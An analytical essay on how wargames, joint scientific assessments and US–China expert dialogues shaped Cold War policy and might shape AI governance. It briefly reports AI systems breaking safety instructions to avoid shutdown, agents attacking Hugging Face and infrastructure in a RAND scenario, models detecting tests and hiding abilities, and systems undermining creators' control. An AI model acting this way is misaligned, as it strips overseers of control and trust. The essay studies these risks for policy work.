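East Germany began building the Berlin Wall in August 1961. Within a month, officials from the State Department, the Defense Department and the White House were playing a game about what the United States should do if the crisis got worse. Thomas Schelling had come up with the idea, and Henry Kissinger was among the players, according to the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford that keeps an archive of wargames. The planners worried about leaks, so they gave the game the cover name "Conference on NATO Long Range Planning".

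The game ran from 8 to 11 September, with four moves and two teams of about four people each, according to the Hoover Institution's *BERLIN CRISIS Game, 1961* (1961). The game began with a domestic episode in Germany and escalated to a nuclear showdown. A second game followed at Camp David, the presidential retreat, at the end of the month.

A veteran of American games of the early 1960s told the broadcaster WGBH that the organizers tried to put players in situations where they would have to act fairly aggressively. He had expected such situations to be easy to invent, but they turned out to be hard. This is mildly reassuring about the players, but it is weaker evidence of how a frightened government would behave, since no player had to deal with troops under fire or an angry legislature.

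The Berlin games had an obvious way to influence policy, because some of the players worked for the departments that would handle a real crisis. But the players were also living through a real crisis, so if an official became more cautious about Berlin that autumn, the cause could have been the game, the newspapers or his job.

### Vietnam, 1964

The SIGMA games are better evidence of what happens to a warning. The first game of 1964 ran from 6 to 9 April, with three teams of about 15 people from the government, the military and the intelligence agencies, according to the Joint War Games Agency's *Sigma I-64 Final Report* (1964). The blue team played the United States and South Vietnam, the red team played North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, and a yellow team played China. The organizers wanted to test proposed American strategies as the fighting escalated. They held another game late that summer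 without the Chinese team. General Earle Wheeler, one of the country's most senior officers, led the team playing North Vietnam, according to Kempster's *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (1985).

The whole series ran from 1962 to 1967. According to War on the Rocks, an online magazine about security policy, the games indicated that the United States could not win by strategic bombing alone, could not fight and win a limited war, and could not control how the conflict escalated. The organizers got much the same result even when they changed the scenarios, rules and players, which makes the finding unusually solid for a wargame.

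A few months after the second game of 1964, the United States began sustained bombing of North Vietnam. War on the Rocks found little evidence that the games had changed any important decision.

The generals and officials who played were insiders, so lack of access doesn't explain this. Ford writes in *The US Decision to Go Big*, a CIA history, that senior policymakers ignored both intelligence judgments and wargame results that didn't support their plans. They were moving toward bombing because they believed it was the only hope of preventing a collapse of morale in South Vietnam. A warning that bombing would fail gave them no other way to prevent that collapse, so to accept it they would have had to consider giving up the goal, which is complex learning. RAND's study of bomber bases had required a much smaller change from the Air Force, because it included a cheaper plan for doing the same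 job.

John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense, reacted similarly to RAND's research on the war. According to the Hoover Institution, he could not believe the findings and told the researchers that if they were right, "we are fighting on the wrong side of this war". He understood what the findings implied and took that as a reason to doubt them.

The Pentagon also used games to study missile defense. The Hoover Institution's *Sigma II-67 and Beta I Game Report* (1967) describes two senior-level games, run in parallel from 20 April to 16 May 1967, about what might follow if the United States and the Soviet Union deployed new strategic weapons, especially ABM systems. The games ended less than six weeks before McNamara's lunch with Kosygin at Glassboro. American officials could use them to practice the argument over missile defense, but only against other Americans playing the Soviet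 side.

### Ivy League and Proud Prophet

Ivy League took place in March 1982. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Exercise IVY LEAGUE 82* (1981) calls it a "procedural command post exercise", of a type they sponsored every two years. It was meant to test communications and procedures for use before and during a nuclear attack, and Canada took part. In a memorandum to President Reagan, the Department of Defense (1982) asked that White House and National Security Council staff take part from their own offices to make the exercise more realistic. Two linked exercises covered the survival of the presidency and of the government.

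Reagan had received his first full briefing on American nuclear war plans on 26 February, days before the exercise began. The briefing papers predicted up to 80 million American losses in a Soviet attack, according to History News Network's *Reagan's Nuclear War Briefing Declassified*. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War* notes that they also listed Soviet leaders among the main targets of American retaliation. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs recommended inviting Reagan and Vice President Bush to watch parts of the exercise, according to the Department of Defense's *Exercise IVY LEAGUE* (1982).

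The Ivy League exercise is not evidence about whether a limited nuclear war would stay limited, because its organizers had already settled the escalation. According to the advance memorandum to Reagan, players would first release a few nuclear weapons selectively and then carry out the main war plan. The exercise might still have made a president feel what the plan meant. Reagan's diary did not mention Soviet fears of an attack until November 1983, so if the events of early 1982 changed him, they probably affected how he felt about nuclear war more than how he understood the Soviet leadership.

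Proud Prophet, played in 1983, was a real game with an outcome that was not set in advance. According to the encyclopedia article *Proud Prophet*, Phillip Karber, who helped create the game, made it possible for the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to play. He also had an independent observer record how both sides made their decisions. Players were supposed to learn what might trigger a war, what they would have to decide while a threat was still ambiguous, and how early choices affected later fighting. The game ended in an all-out nuclear war that killed nearly half a billion people, and starvation and radiation then killed many of the survivors.

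Paul Bracken, a political scientist at Yale, argued in *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012) that this result shocked the Reagan administration. In his account, officials stopped talking carelessly about fighting a nuclear war and dropped ideas such as early nuclear use from American strategy.

This is the strongest claim anyone makes for a single wargame, and it is plausible because the people who could change the strategy could also play. But the evidence is weaker than the claim. Bracken published it almost 30 years after the event, and the government released only part of its file on the game, and not until December 2012. The administration also had other reasons to speak more carefully after 1983, including protests, alarm in Moscow and a coming election. A memorandum from the months after the game that cited it as the reason for removing an option from a war plan would be much better evidence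 than a change in the tone of speeches.

### Exercises on advanced AI

In Intelligence Rising, players represent the United States, China and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, and race to build more powerful systems. Facilitators who had overseen 43 games in four years reported that races tended to destabilize the simulated world and that cooperation between countries was crucial for avoiding catastrophe. They also saw players struggle to reconcile corporate and government interests. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge says in its account of the game, *Intelligence Rising*, that evaluators also survey players before and after play. Those surveys would be more useful than the facilitators' reports for judging whether anyone changed their mind. CSER has promised publications based on the surveys and on observation of play.

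The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the development of AI, published a scenario called AI 2027. According to its *About Us* page, it offers to run its tabletop exercise for other groups or let them run it themselves. The project held about 25 exercises while writing the scenario, according to one reader's guide to *AI 2027*. Other organizations have since borrowed the format. Sentient Futures' *AGIxAnimals Wargame* describes a version with four rounds in three hours, in which people played governments, AI companies, meat producers, animal advocates and journalists. The organizers ran the original exercise unchanged to learn how it worked before writing their own starting scenario. They picked players who might influence the animal movement.

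RAND has the largest program. In *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, it claims to have run "hundreds" of simulations about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. RAND's standard exercise takes two hours and requires no preparation. Ten to 16 people play the senior officials who advise the president on national security, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. They discuss a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, recommend a response, and then hear how the situation has changed, usually for the worse.

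*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. In it, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. In the second turn, set a week later, players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents are spreading around the world and taking over factories.

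The players' advice depended almost entirely on whom they blamed:

| Suspected attacker | What players wanted to do | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| Rogue AI agents | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agents from spreading | Necessary partner |

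These responses were hard to combine, because the United States could hardly mobilize against China while asking for its help. Players therefore wanted better ways to trace an attack. In all four runs, they also wanted to set up a back channel to Beijing for dealing with rogue AI before any crisis. They were less sure how to fight the agents, and their ideas ranged from isolating a data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

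The scenario's central uncertainty was fairly realistic, since OpenAI took about a week to work out that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face.

Players of another RAND scenario, Two Moonshots, had more trouble agreeing about China. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarizes six runs in which Beijing commits $200 billion to reaching AGI within 12 months. An American company then claims to have reached it first and asks for government help. Players who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American development or slow down China's. Those who worried more about the safety of humanity were willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. The exercise seems to have revealed players' existing beliefs more than it changed them.

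RAND has since run exercises with more officials. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises in which an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. The 119 participants included senior government officials. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members facing an AI-enabled crisis.

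### Whether players change their minds

Almost any game will produce something that looks like a finding. Robot Insurgency withheld the attacker's identity from players, who then said they needed to know it. It told them that the threat had spread around the world, and they said they would need help from other countries. The players might well have been right, but the exercise would have been more informative if they had reached a conclusion the scenario didn't point to. In 1956, RAND's own analysts had complained of the same fault in government wargames.

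The early AI 2027 exercises helped shape the scenario, and many players in later ones have presumably read it. If those players also end up in a race between the United States and China, they may be repeating what they read.

The number of players overstates the amount of evidence too. Fifty people took part in Robot Insurgency, but they sat in only four rooms, and people who talk for two hours influence one another. Suppose a fifth of the variation in their opinions came from which room they were in. With an average of 12.5 players a room, statisticians would divide 50 by 1 + (11.5 × 0.2), or 3.3, and count the 50 opinions as about 15 independent ones. The figure of a fifth is made up, but the real one is unlikely to be zero.

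Thirty-three of the 50 players were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, and 11 of the 17 current or former officials played in a single run. RAND's researchers looked mainly for officials whose offices dealt with AI or national security, and for others who had shown an interest in AI. That suited the exercise's purpose, which was to collect good ideas for handling a crisis, but it made the exercise a poor test of whether a skeptical official would come away worried.

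Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people before and after a Harvard talk, asking among other things how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something nearly as bad. They could match the answers of 89 people. Newcomers to the subject gave higher estimates afterward, but self-described experts did not. Soares had co-written the book under discussion, the audience had chosen to come, and nobody knows how long the change lasted. Still, if games work the same way as this talk, they would probably change fewer minds when organizers invite mostly specialists.

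At the end of Robot Insurgency, RAND asked the players to look back on their first decisions, but it had not surveyed their beliefs beforehand. As early as 1965, in *A Survey Study of the M.I.T. Political-Military Gaming Experience*, Barringer and Whaley asked former players of MIT's games about the experience and its effects, and had them rate gaming for various uses. Players can say what they think they learned, but their memories of what they used to believe are not very reliable.

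A better test would not cost much more. Organizers could randomly assign half of 100 officials to play the game and give the other half a briefing with the same facts. Everyone would answer the same questions beforehand, immediately afterward and six months later. Comparing the groups would show whether playing has more effect than a briefing, and the last survey would show whether that effect lasts once officials are back at work. The test would not show whether playing changes policy, and SIGMA is a reason not to assume that it does.

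### Playing against real opponents

A red team is limited by how well it understands the opponent. American players in Robot Insurgency could agree in every run that they wanted a back channel to Beijing, but they couldn't find out whether anyone there would use it. A Chinese player could say who would have to approve a reply and how long that would take. He might also say that an American request to shut down networks looked like the start of an attack.

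A joint game would be most useful if it simulated an incident that both governments say they want to handle together. Each delegation could receive different pieces of evidence about an AI agent of unknown origin and have to decide how much to share. They could test the incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September 2026 and see which questions it leaves open. In a second round, the delegations could swap countries. The Americans may learn more from having to defend Beijing's silence to their Chinese colleagues than from complaining about it.

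Both governments would have good reason to be wary, because a realistic game could reveal how each responds to a cyberattack. Using retired officials and invented companies would reduce that danger, but it would also make the game less realistic, and someone would still have to report the results to serving officials. Chinese or American players who knew their superiors would read a transcript might just repeat official positions, much as Soviet scientists did at the larger Pugwash meetings.

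The two delegations could also leave with opposite lessons, as India and Pakistan did from their standoff in 2001–2002. If the crisis ended peacefully, the American players might conclude that their threats had worked, while the Chinese players might think their own side had been generous. Before the debrief, organizers should ask each delegation separately what happened and why, because everyone will start to agree on one story during the debrief.

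## Joint scientific assessments

Governments in a negotiation have to agree on the facts, but each has reason to suspect the other's scientists. One way to deal with this is a joint scientific assessment, in which experts from several countries, including rivals, write a report for governments on the state of the evidence.

An ordinary scientific paper gives one team's result. A Soviet official could dismiss an American paper on detecting nuclear tests as propaganda unless a physicist he trusted told him otherwise. If that physicist had helped write a joint assessment, the official could ask him whether the findings were sound and would not need to trust any American. A public assessment also makes it harder for a leader to pick the one expert who agrees with him, because the experts have already jointly stated what they know.

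### Detecting nuclear tests, 1958

Khrushchev at first refused to let experts discuss how to monitor a test ban, because he considered the ban a political matter. In April 1958 Eisenhower answered that such studies were "necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) explains that the Soviets took this to mean a treaty would follow, but the Americans wanted to find out whether one was possible.

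Scientists from eight countries, four from each bloc, met in Geneva on 1 July. Secretary of State Dulles told reporters he did not expect the Americans to need political guidance, and the State Department sent only three fairly junior observers. The Soviet delegation included Semyon Tsarapkin, a senior diplomat.

The experts soon agreed on how to detect explosions in the air and the oceans. Underground explosions were much harder to detect, because the only evidence of a deeply buried one is the shaking it causes, and earthquakes shake the ground too. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so every distant instrument should first record the ground moving up, while in an earthquake some should first record it moving down. But this first movement is faint and easily lost in background noise, so monitors need many good instruments. The experts had data from only one contained underground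 nuclear explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier.

The Soviets proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. The Americans calculated that it would take about 650 posts to identify 90 percent of events as strong as a one-kiloton explosion. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, which he thought could identify 90 percent of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to investigate the events that remained unidentified. The Soviets expected about 20 of these a year and the Americans about 100.

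After seven weeks, the experts recommended a system based on Penney's. They did not settle who could order an inspection. The West wanted every suspicious event inspected, while the Soviets wanted each case decided by a commission in which each member had a veto.

Eisenhower proposed formal negotiations almost immediately, on 22 August. Few assessments have led so directly to a political decision. According to Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, Eisenhower had insisted that political talks wait until scientists agreed on a monitoring system. He would therefore have found it awkward to refuse once they agreed.

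### The same data, two answers

The United States set off several more underground explosions that October, and their seismic signals were only about 60 percent as strong as scientists had expected from the Rainier data. American seismologists therefore raised the threshold for reliable monitoring from 5 kilotons to about 20, though they admitted that their data were inadequate. James Fisk, who had led the American experts at Geneva, told officials that further tests could move the estimate either way, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. The officials decided to reopen the question anyway, and their negotiators told the Soviets on 5 January 1959, less than five months after the joint finding.

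For most of the year, Soviet diplomats refused to consider the new data. When the scientists met again in November, they disagreed about nearly everything. Barth, who read the verbatim records, found that each scientist's position matched his nationality.

Much of the argument was about which measurements to count. Seismic waves are weak between roughly 1,100 and 2,500 kilometers from an explosion because of how the earth's interior bends them. The Soviets wanted to leave out measurements from that zone, and the Americans wanted to use them all. Each side then fitted its own formula relating an explosion's yield in kilotons, Y, to its seismic magnitude, M.

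| | 1958 experts | Americans, 1959 | Soviets, 1959 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | One test only | M = 3.65 + log Y | M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y |
| Magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion | Not comparable | 3.65 | 4.2 |
| Earthquakes a year stronger than that explosion | 10,000 | 25,000 | 3,000 |

The two formulas differ by only about a tenth of a magnitude for a 20-kiloton explosion, but by more than half a magnitude for a one-kiloton explosion. Because small earthquakes are so common, the gap at one kiloton meant the Americans expected monitors to have to sort through eight times as many of them as the Soviets expected.

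The Americans also presented a theory that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which might weaken the signal by a factor of 300. The Soviets were outraged that a government supposedly seeking a ban was studying how to evade one. One of them suggested that a cavity might instead strengthen the signal. The physicist Hans Bethe, one of the two Americans who defended the theory, strongly supported arms control, which suggests that the Americans were not merely reciting a political position. Barth found no sign that the Soviets were insincere either. There was so little data that honest scientists could interpret it in the way that suited their governments.

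The Americans were far too pessimistic. Carl Romney, a seismologist for the US Air Force, told Congress in 1959 that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. Richards and Zavales put the true number at about zero. By the late 1960s, monitors had the capability the United States had wanted in 1963, though nobody had built the Geneva network. The United States had learned something false, in Levy's neutral sense of learning, and this mistake helped keep underground tests out of the 1963 treaty's ban.

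The dispute led the Defense Department to increase government funding for seismology more than thirtyfold in the early 1960s. This improved the science, but the results came several years too late for the negotiators. Even with better instruments, the two governments would have had other reasons to disagree about inspections.

### Nuclear winter

In the 1980s American and Soviet scientists also studied in parallel whether smoke and dust from a nuclear war would block enough sunlight to cool the earth. They exchanged findings and appeared together in public.

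The best-known American study, by Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Carl Sagan and others, appeared in *Science* in December 1983 and became known as TTAPS, after their initials. In its main scenario, a war with 5,000 megatons of explosions lifted about 960 million tons of fine dust into the air. The dust, together with smoke from burning cities, kept land temperatures below freezing for about three months, and temperatures took about a year to begin returning to normal. The Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, a weapons laboratory, reached similar conclusions. It estimated internally in 1983 that a full-scale war could cut the light reaching the ground in the Northern Hemisphere by 90 percent or more and cool the continents by up to 30°C, according to a National Security Archive posting reprinted by Portside (2024).

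In Moscow, Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov used a three-dimensional model of the atmosphere that also allowed for the heat stored in the oceans. Their results were widely reported as independent confirmation. *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984), by the US Central Intelligence Agency, disputed this. It said that the Soviet work was derived almost entirely from American ideas, data and models, and that the inputs to the early American models had greatly exaggerated the effects of smoke. It also said that Soviet scientists admitted large uncertainties in private while calling the effects certain in public.

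The CIA had its own reasons to be skeptical of a Soviet campaign for disarmament, and its analysts said they were not judging whether the hypothesis was true. But their point about independence is sound. If two models start with a smoke estimate that is double the true amount, both will predict too much cooling. The Soviet model could test the American treatment of winds and oceans, but not the smoke estimate, which mattered most.

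Both governments paid attention to nuclear winter but did little about it, and it is hard to name a weapon that either country gave up as a result. The United States spent about $3.5 million on research in fiscal 1985 and planned to spend $5.5 million the next year, according to *Nuclear Winter*, a report by the congressional audit office (GAO). Consultants told the Pentagon that evacuating cities might not improve people's long-term chances of survival (Los Angeles Times, *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*). President Reagan called nuclear winter "theoretically possible", and a 1988 government study projected severe disruption of food production (National Security Archive, 2022).

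The CIA analysts had expected this from Moscow. Soviet war plans relied on massive strikes, and accepting nuclear winter would have meant rethinking them, so the analysts predicted that Soviet officials would demand a standard of proof that scientists probably could not meet. American officials had reacted similarly to the wargames about bombing North Vietnam.

KAUST, Stenchikov's present university, makes a much larger claim. Its *Professor Georgiy Stenchikov receives the Future of Life Award* (2022) says that agreement between American and Soviet scientists helped persuade Reagan and Gorbachev that nobody could win a nuclear war. A prize announcement is poor evidence for this, and Reagan had called for the elimination of nuclear weapons months before TTAPS appeared. The claim is more plausible for Gorbachev. His advisers, according to Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control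 advisers*, included Yevgeny Velikhov, a Soviet physicist who had testified on nuclear winter at a US Senate forum. Velikhov could therefore have told Gorbachev about nuclear winter directly, but that does not show how much the idea affected him.

### When governments act on an assessment

The usual example of successful scientific assessment is the work on damage to the ozone layer. Scientists had a fairly narrow question to answer, whether a small group of industrial chemicals was causing the damage, and manufacturers could develop substitutes. Governments agreed to limit those chemicals in the 1987 Montreal Protocol. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has reported to governments since 1990 with far more scientists, yet the world emits much more carbon dioxide than it did then. To cut emissions, a government that fully accepts the panel's findings still has to change how its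 people produce energy, food and steel.

The Geneva experts also had a narrow question, and Penney's network was a remedy of sorts, though it required foreign monitors on Soviet soil. The obvious remedy for nuclear winter was a deep cut in both arsenals. AI looks more like climate, because people use it for many purposes and experts do not agree on a remedy. Even a very good assessment may therefore change little.

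### The International AI Safety Report

The main AI assessment began at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, where 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. The first *International AI Safety Report* appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the second report, told China Daily that governments had many questions about AI and little agreement on the technical facts.

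Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the project and has final responsibility for it. More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition. The British government's AI Security Institute and Bengio's institute in Quebec served as the secretariat. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reviewed drafts, as did an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organizations.

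China nominated a member of that panel, and two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing were senior advisers. The United States backed the first edition but not the second. Many of the writers work at American universities, so the report had American expertise, but officials in Washington have no government nominee to ask about it. China's participation does not amount to an endorsement, because the panel gave only technical feedback and a disclaimer states that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it.

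Bengio and colleagues found that AI systems were improving quickly but unevenly. By early 2026, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Several companies had added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Testing had also become less reliable, because models more often recognized when they were being tested. Bengio and colleagues wrote that progress until 2030 might slow, continue at the same pace or accelerate dramatically, but they made no policy recommendations.

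The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma". Officials who act too early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

### The UN panel

The United Nations General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms. They first met in person in April 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, just before all the UN's member states were due to discuss AI in Geneva. Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, are the co-chairs.

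Two of the panel's members, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, come from the United States, and two come from China. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) identifies the Chinese members as Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba's cloud business, and Haitao Song, who heads an AI institute in Shanghai. All the members serve in a personal capacity, so their agreement does not commit the US or Chinese government. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) claims a "broad consensus" but does not expect any member to endorse every point.

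The panel's main finding is that AI is improving faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern it. Government experts mostly see the test data that companies choose to share. No reliable methods exist for controlling highly autonomous systems, and in laboratory experiments some systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The panel warns that the gap between what AI can do and how well people can manage the risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It also reports that the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 percent, so most governments cannot examine the leading systems themselves.

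Its version of the evidence dilemma is more one-sided than Bengio and colleagues', because it warns that officials may get the evidence they need too late to decide but omits the danger of acting too early. The test-ban talks support the warning, since proof that seismologists could monitor a ban arrived after the best chance for one had passed. They also illustrate the danger of acting too early, since Eisenhower's government lost confidence in the 1958 system because it read a few new measurements too pessimistically.

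The two AI assessments overlap too much to confirm each other independently. Bengio leads or co-leads both, and at least two members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers on the 2026 safety report. Both groups also draw on much the same research. Their agreement shows that these experts hold a settled view, but it adds less evidence than agreement between two separate reviews would.

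### Weighing the objections

Critics of assessments often worry that consensus dilutes the findings. The Geneva experts did compromise, since the Americans had proposed a network that could identify much smaller explosions. But the UN panel kept some alarming conclusions even with Chinese, American and Russian members. The breadth of its summary is more of a problem, because it covers breast cancer, teachers, minority languages, deepfakes and loss of control, and readers can choose what to stress. *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted Bengio's warning that science cannot guarantee AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The Fudan commentary gave more attention to poorer countries and the contribution of Chinese open models.

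The panel also left out military AI, which its mandate excludes. Governments therefore have no UN assessment of the AI risk most like the nuclear one, which is a malfunction or misreading between armed rivals.

Annual reports are slow relative to AI progress. The UN panel cites a finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. Its next annual report is due in May 2027, ten months after the first. At that rate, if AI could complete one-day tasks when the first report appeared, it would be able to complete tasks of roughly three to six days by the second. Shorter updates can help. Bengio's team issued one on safeguards, *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025), in November 2025, and the UN panel has promised briefs on fast-moving subjects.

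General findings stay useful longer than measurements. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face less than two weeks after the panel wrote that nobody could guarantee AI agents would follow instructions. The panel could not have predicted the attack, but an official who had read its report had less reason to be surprised by it.

Neither AI assessment obliges governments to respond. "We can no longer say we did not know," the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said at the launch, according to UN News (2026), but officials have known about many dangers and done nothing. Eisenhower had tied a specific decision to the Geneva experts' findings, and no government has publicly done that with either AI report.

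Washington and Beijing could try something similar with a narrower question. They might ask American and Chinese experts whether outside testers can tell when an AI model is hiding its abilities, and say in advance how they would respond to either answer. The experts should also agree beforehand on how to handle new data. In 1959 the Soviet delegation's leader, Yevgeny Fedorov, treated the previous year's report as binding, while the Americans considered it out of date. The experts would need access to the most advanced models, but companies own these models, and each government may object to the other's scientists seeing them.

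## AI researcher networks across the US–China divide

Some American and Chinese experts who could carry out such a joint study already meet. Leading computer scientists have signed joint warnings at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and security experts have discussed military AI in private since 2019. Researchers from companies in both countries have helped draw up a list of research priorities in Singapore. Several people belong to more than one of these groups, so the network is smaller than the groups' combined membership.

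### Five red lines

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, shortly before the Bletchley summit. Yoshua Bengio convened the first meeting with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and two scientists at Tsinghua University, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. Yao, like Bengio, has won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. The organizers' website, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, lists three more meetings, in Beijing and Venice in 2024 and in Shanghai in July 2025.

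In Beijing, the scientists agreed on five "red lines", set out in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). AI systems should not be able to copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval and help. They should not unduly increase their own power, or substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. They should not be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own, or consistently mislead their designers and regulators about whether they might cross one of the other lines.

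The scientists wanted governments to register the most powerful models and training runs. A country would have access to world markets only if an international audit found that its rules met common standards. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the lines, and would spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The signatories included the chief executive of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, whose companies would have had to comply.

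The Venice statement added calls for emergency agreements between countries and research into verifying safety claims. In Shanghai, the scientists wrote that some AI systems had already shown the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' control. Eleven people, including two organizers and four scientists from Chinese institutions, signed all of the first three statements.

### Seven years of private talks

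The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that they had held 14 rounds by June 2026. Chris Meserole, who helped start the talks, recalled in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025) that trust was low and people in both capitals were talking about an arms race. The organizers hoped the two countries would agree on norms that others would later adopt, as he thought had happened with nuclear weapons.

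The participants published nothing for the first few years. Before the early rounds, each team wrote memos on subjects such as how AI systems fail, and Meserole considered the memos on failure the most valuable. A government that thinks its rival doesn't understand these failures will expect the rival to rush out unsafe systems, and may neglect safety itself to keep up. A memo from the rival's experts makes that neglect harder to justify, though it can't show that the rival's generals understand the failures too.

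The teams also found that they were using the same words differently, so they built a glossary. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, they compared the definitions that each government's agencies had published, starting with six terms that included "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality". They did not try to agree on one definition of each term. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua said the teams took encouragement from the five long-established nuclear powers, which published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussions.

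At some meetings, Americans and Chinese have played on the same team in wargames about AI accidents. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution designed many of the scenarios so that players could not tell whose system had failed. She also learned which dangers most worried each side by seeing which scenarios it proposed. Officials who wanted a joint game about an AI incident could therefore draw on several years of practice.

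Other groups run similar talks. In May 2024, around the time of the first official AI talks in Geneva, American and Chinese experts with close government ties met in Thailand, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). In October 2025, former officials and experts met in Beijing for the eighth round of a dialogue on the digital economy, which covered AI and semiconductors. They published joint recommendations in the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025).

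### Research priorities from Singapore

Singapore hosted a scientific exchange on AI safety in April 2025 and another on 18 and 19 May 2026. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the second meeting's report, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). They included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and of the Chinese companies Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. One contributor came from Britain's AI Security Institute and two came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. The report lists no contributors from US government bodies.

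Seven of the 14 steering committee members had signed at least one IDAIS statement, and Meserole, who helped start the Brookings talks, was also on the committee. The Singapore report and the IDAIS statements are therefore not independent evidence of what AI researchers in general believe.

The Singapore Consensus leaves out AI policy and focuses on "areas of mutual interest", meaning research that competitors can share without losing much. It compares this with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but work together on aviation safety. One such area of AI research is hardware that would let a company, or even a government, prove that it was keeping a commitment without revealing commercial secrets. Another is tests that still work when an AI model can detect that it is being tested.

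Experts from the two countries also met elsewhere in 2026. R. David Edelman, a member of the American team in the Brookings dialogue, appeared on stage with Xiao Qian at a United Nations conference in Geneva. American experts write in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* that they presented their work on loss of control, including a method for spotting early warning signs, at forums in Shanghai and Beijing. They also held private discussions with Chinese researchers and officials.

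### What reached officials

The clearest match between the private talks and a government text concerns nuclear weapons. By spring 2024 the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had agreed that humans, not AI systems, must control the final decision to use them. Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed the principle in Lima that November. Colin Kahl, who led the American team, mentioned the two events together without claiming that one caused the other. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helped pay for the talks, gave much of the credit to the glossary, but he had an interest in the project's success.

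The experts may well have helped with the wording and reassured each government that the other would accept it. But neither president had much to learn, because leaders seldom want to hand over control of nuclear weapons. The Cold War superpowers reached much the same conclusion about giving control to their own officers, with little discussion.

The experts also suggested a channel for reporting AI incidents before the US government did. In an essay written before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Xiao proposed better communication about major AI incidents. By 20 September, the United States had proposed a notification system for incidents that could threaten national security, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Between the essay and the US proposal, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and players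 in RAND's exercises had already been asking for a back channel to Beijing. The idea had so many possible sources that no one can say how much the essay mattered.

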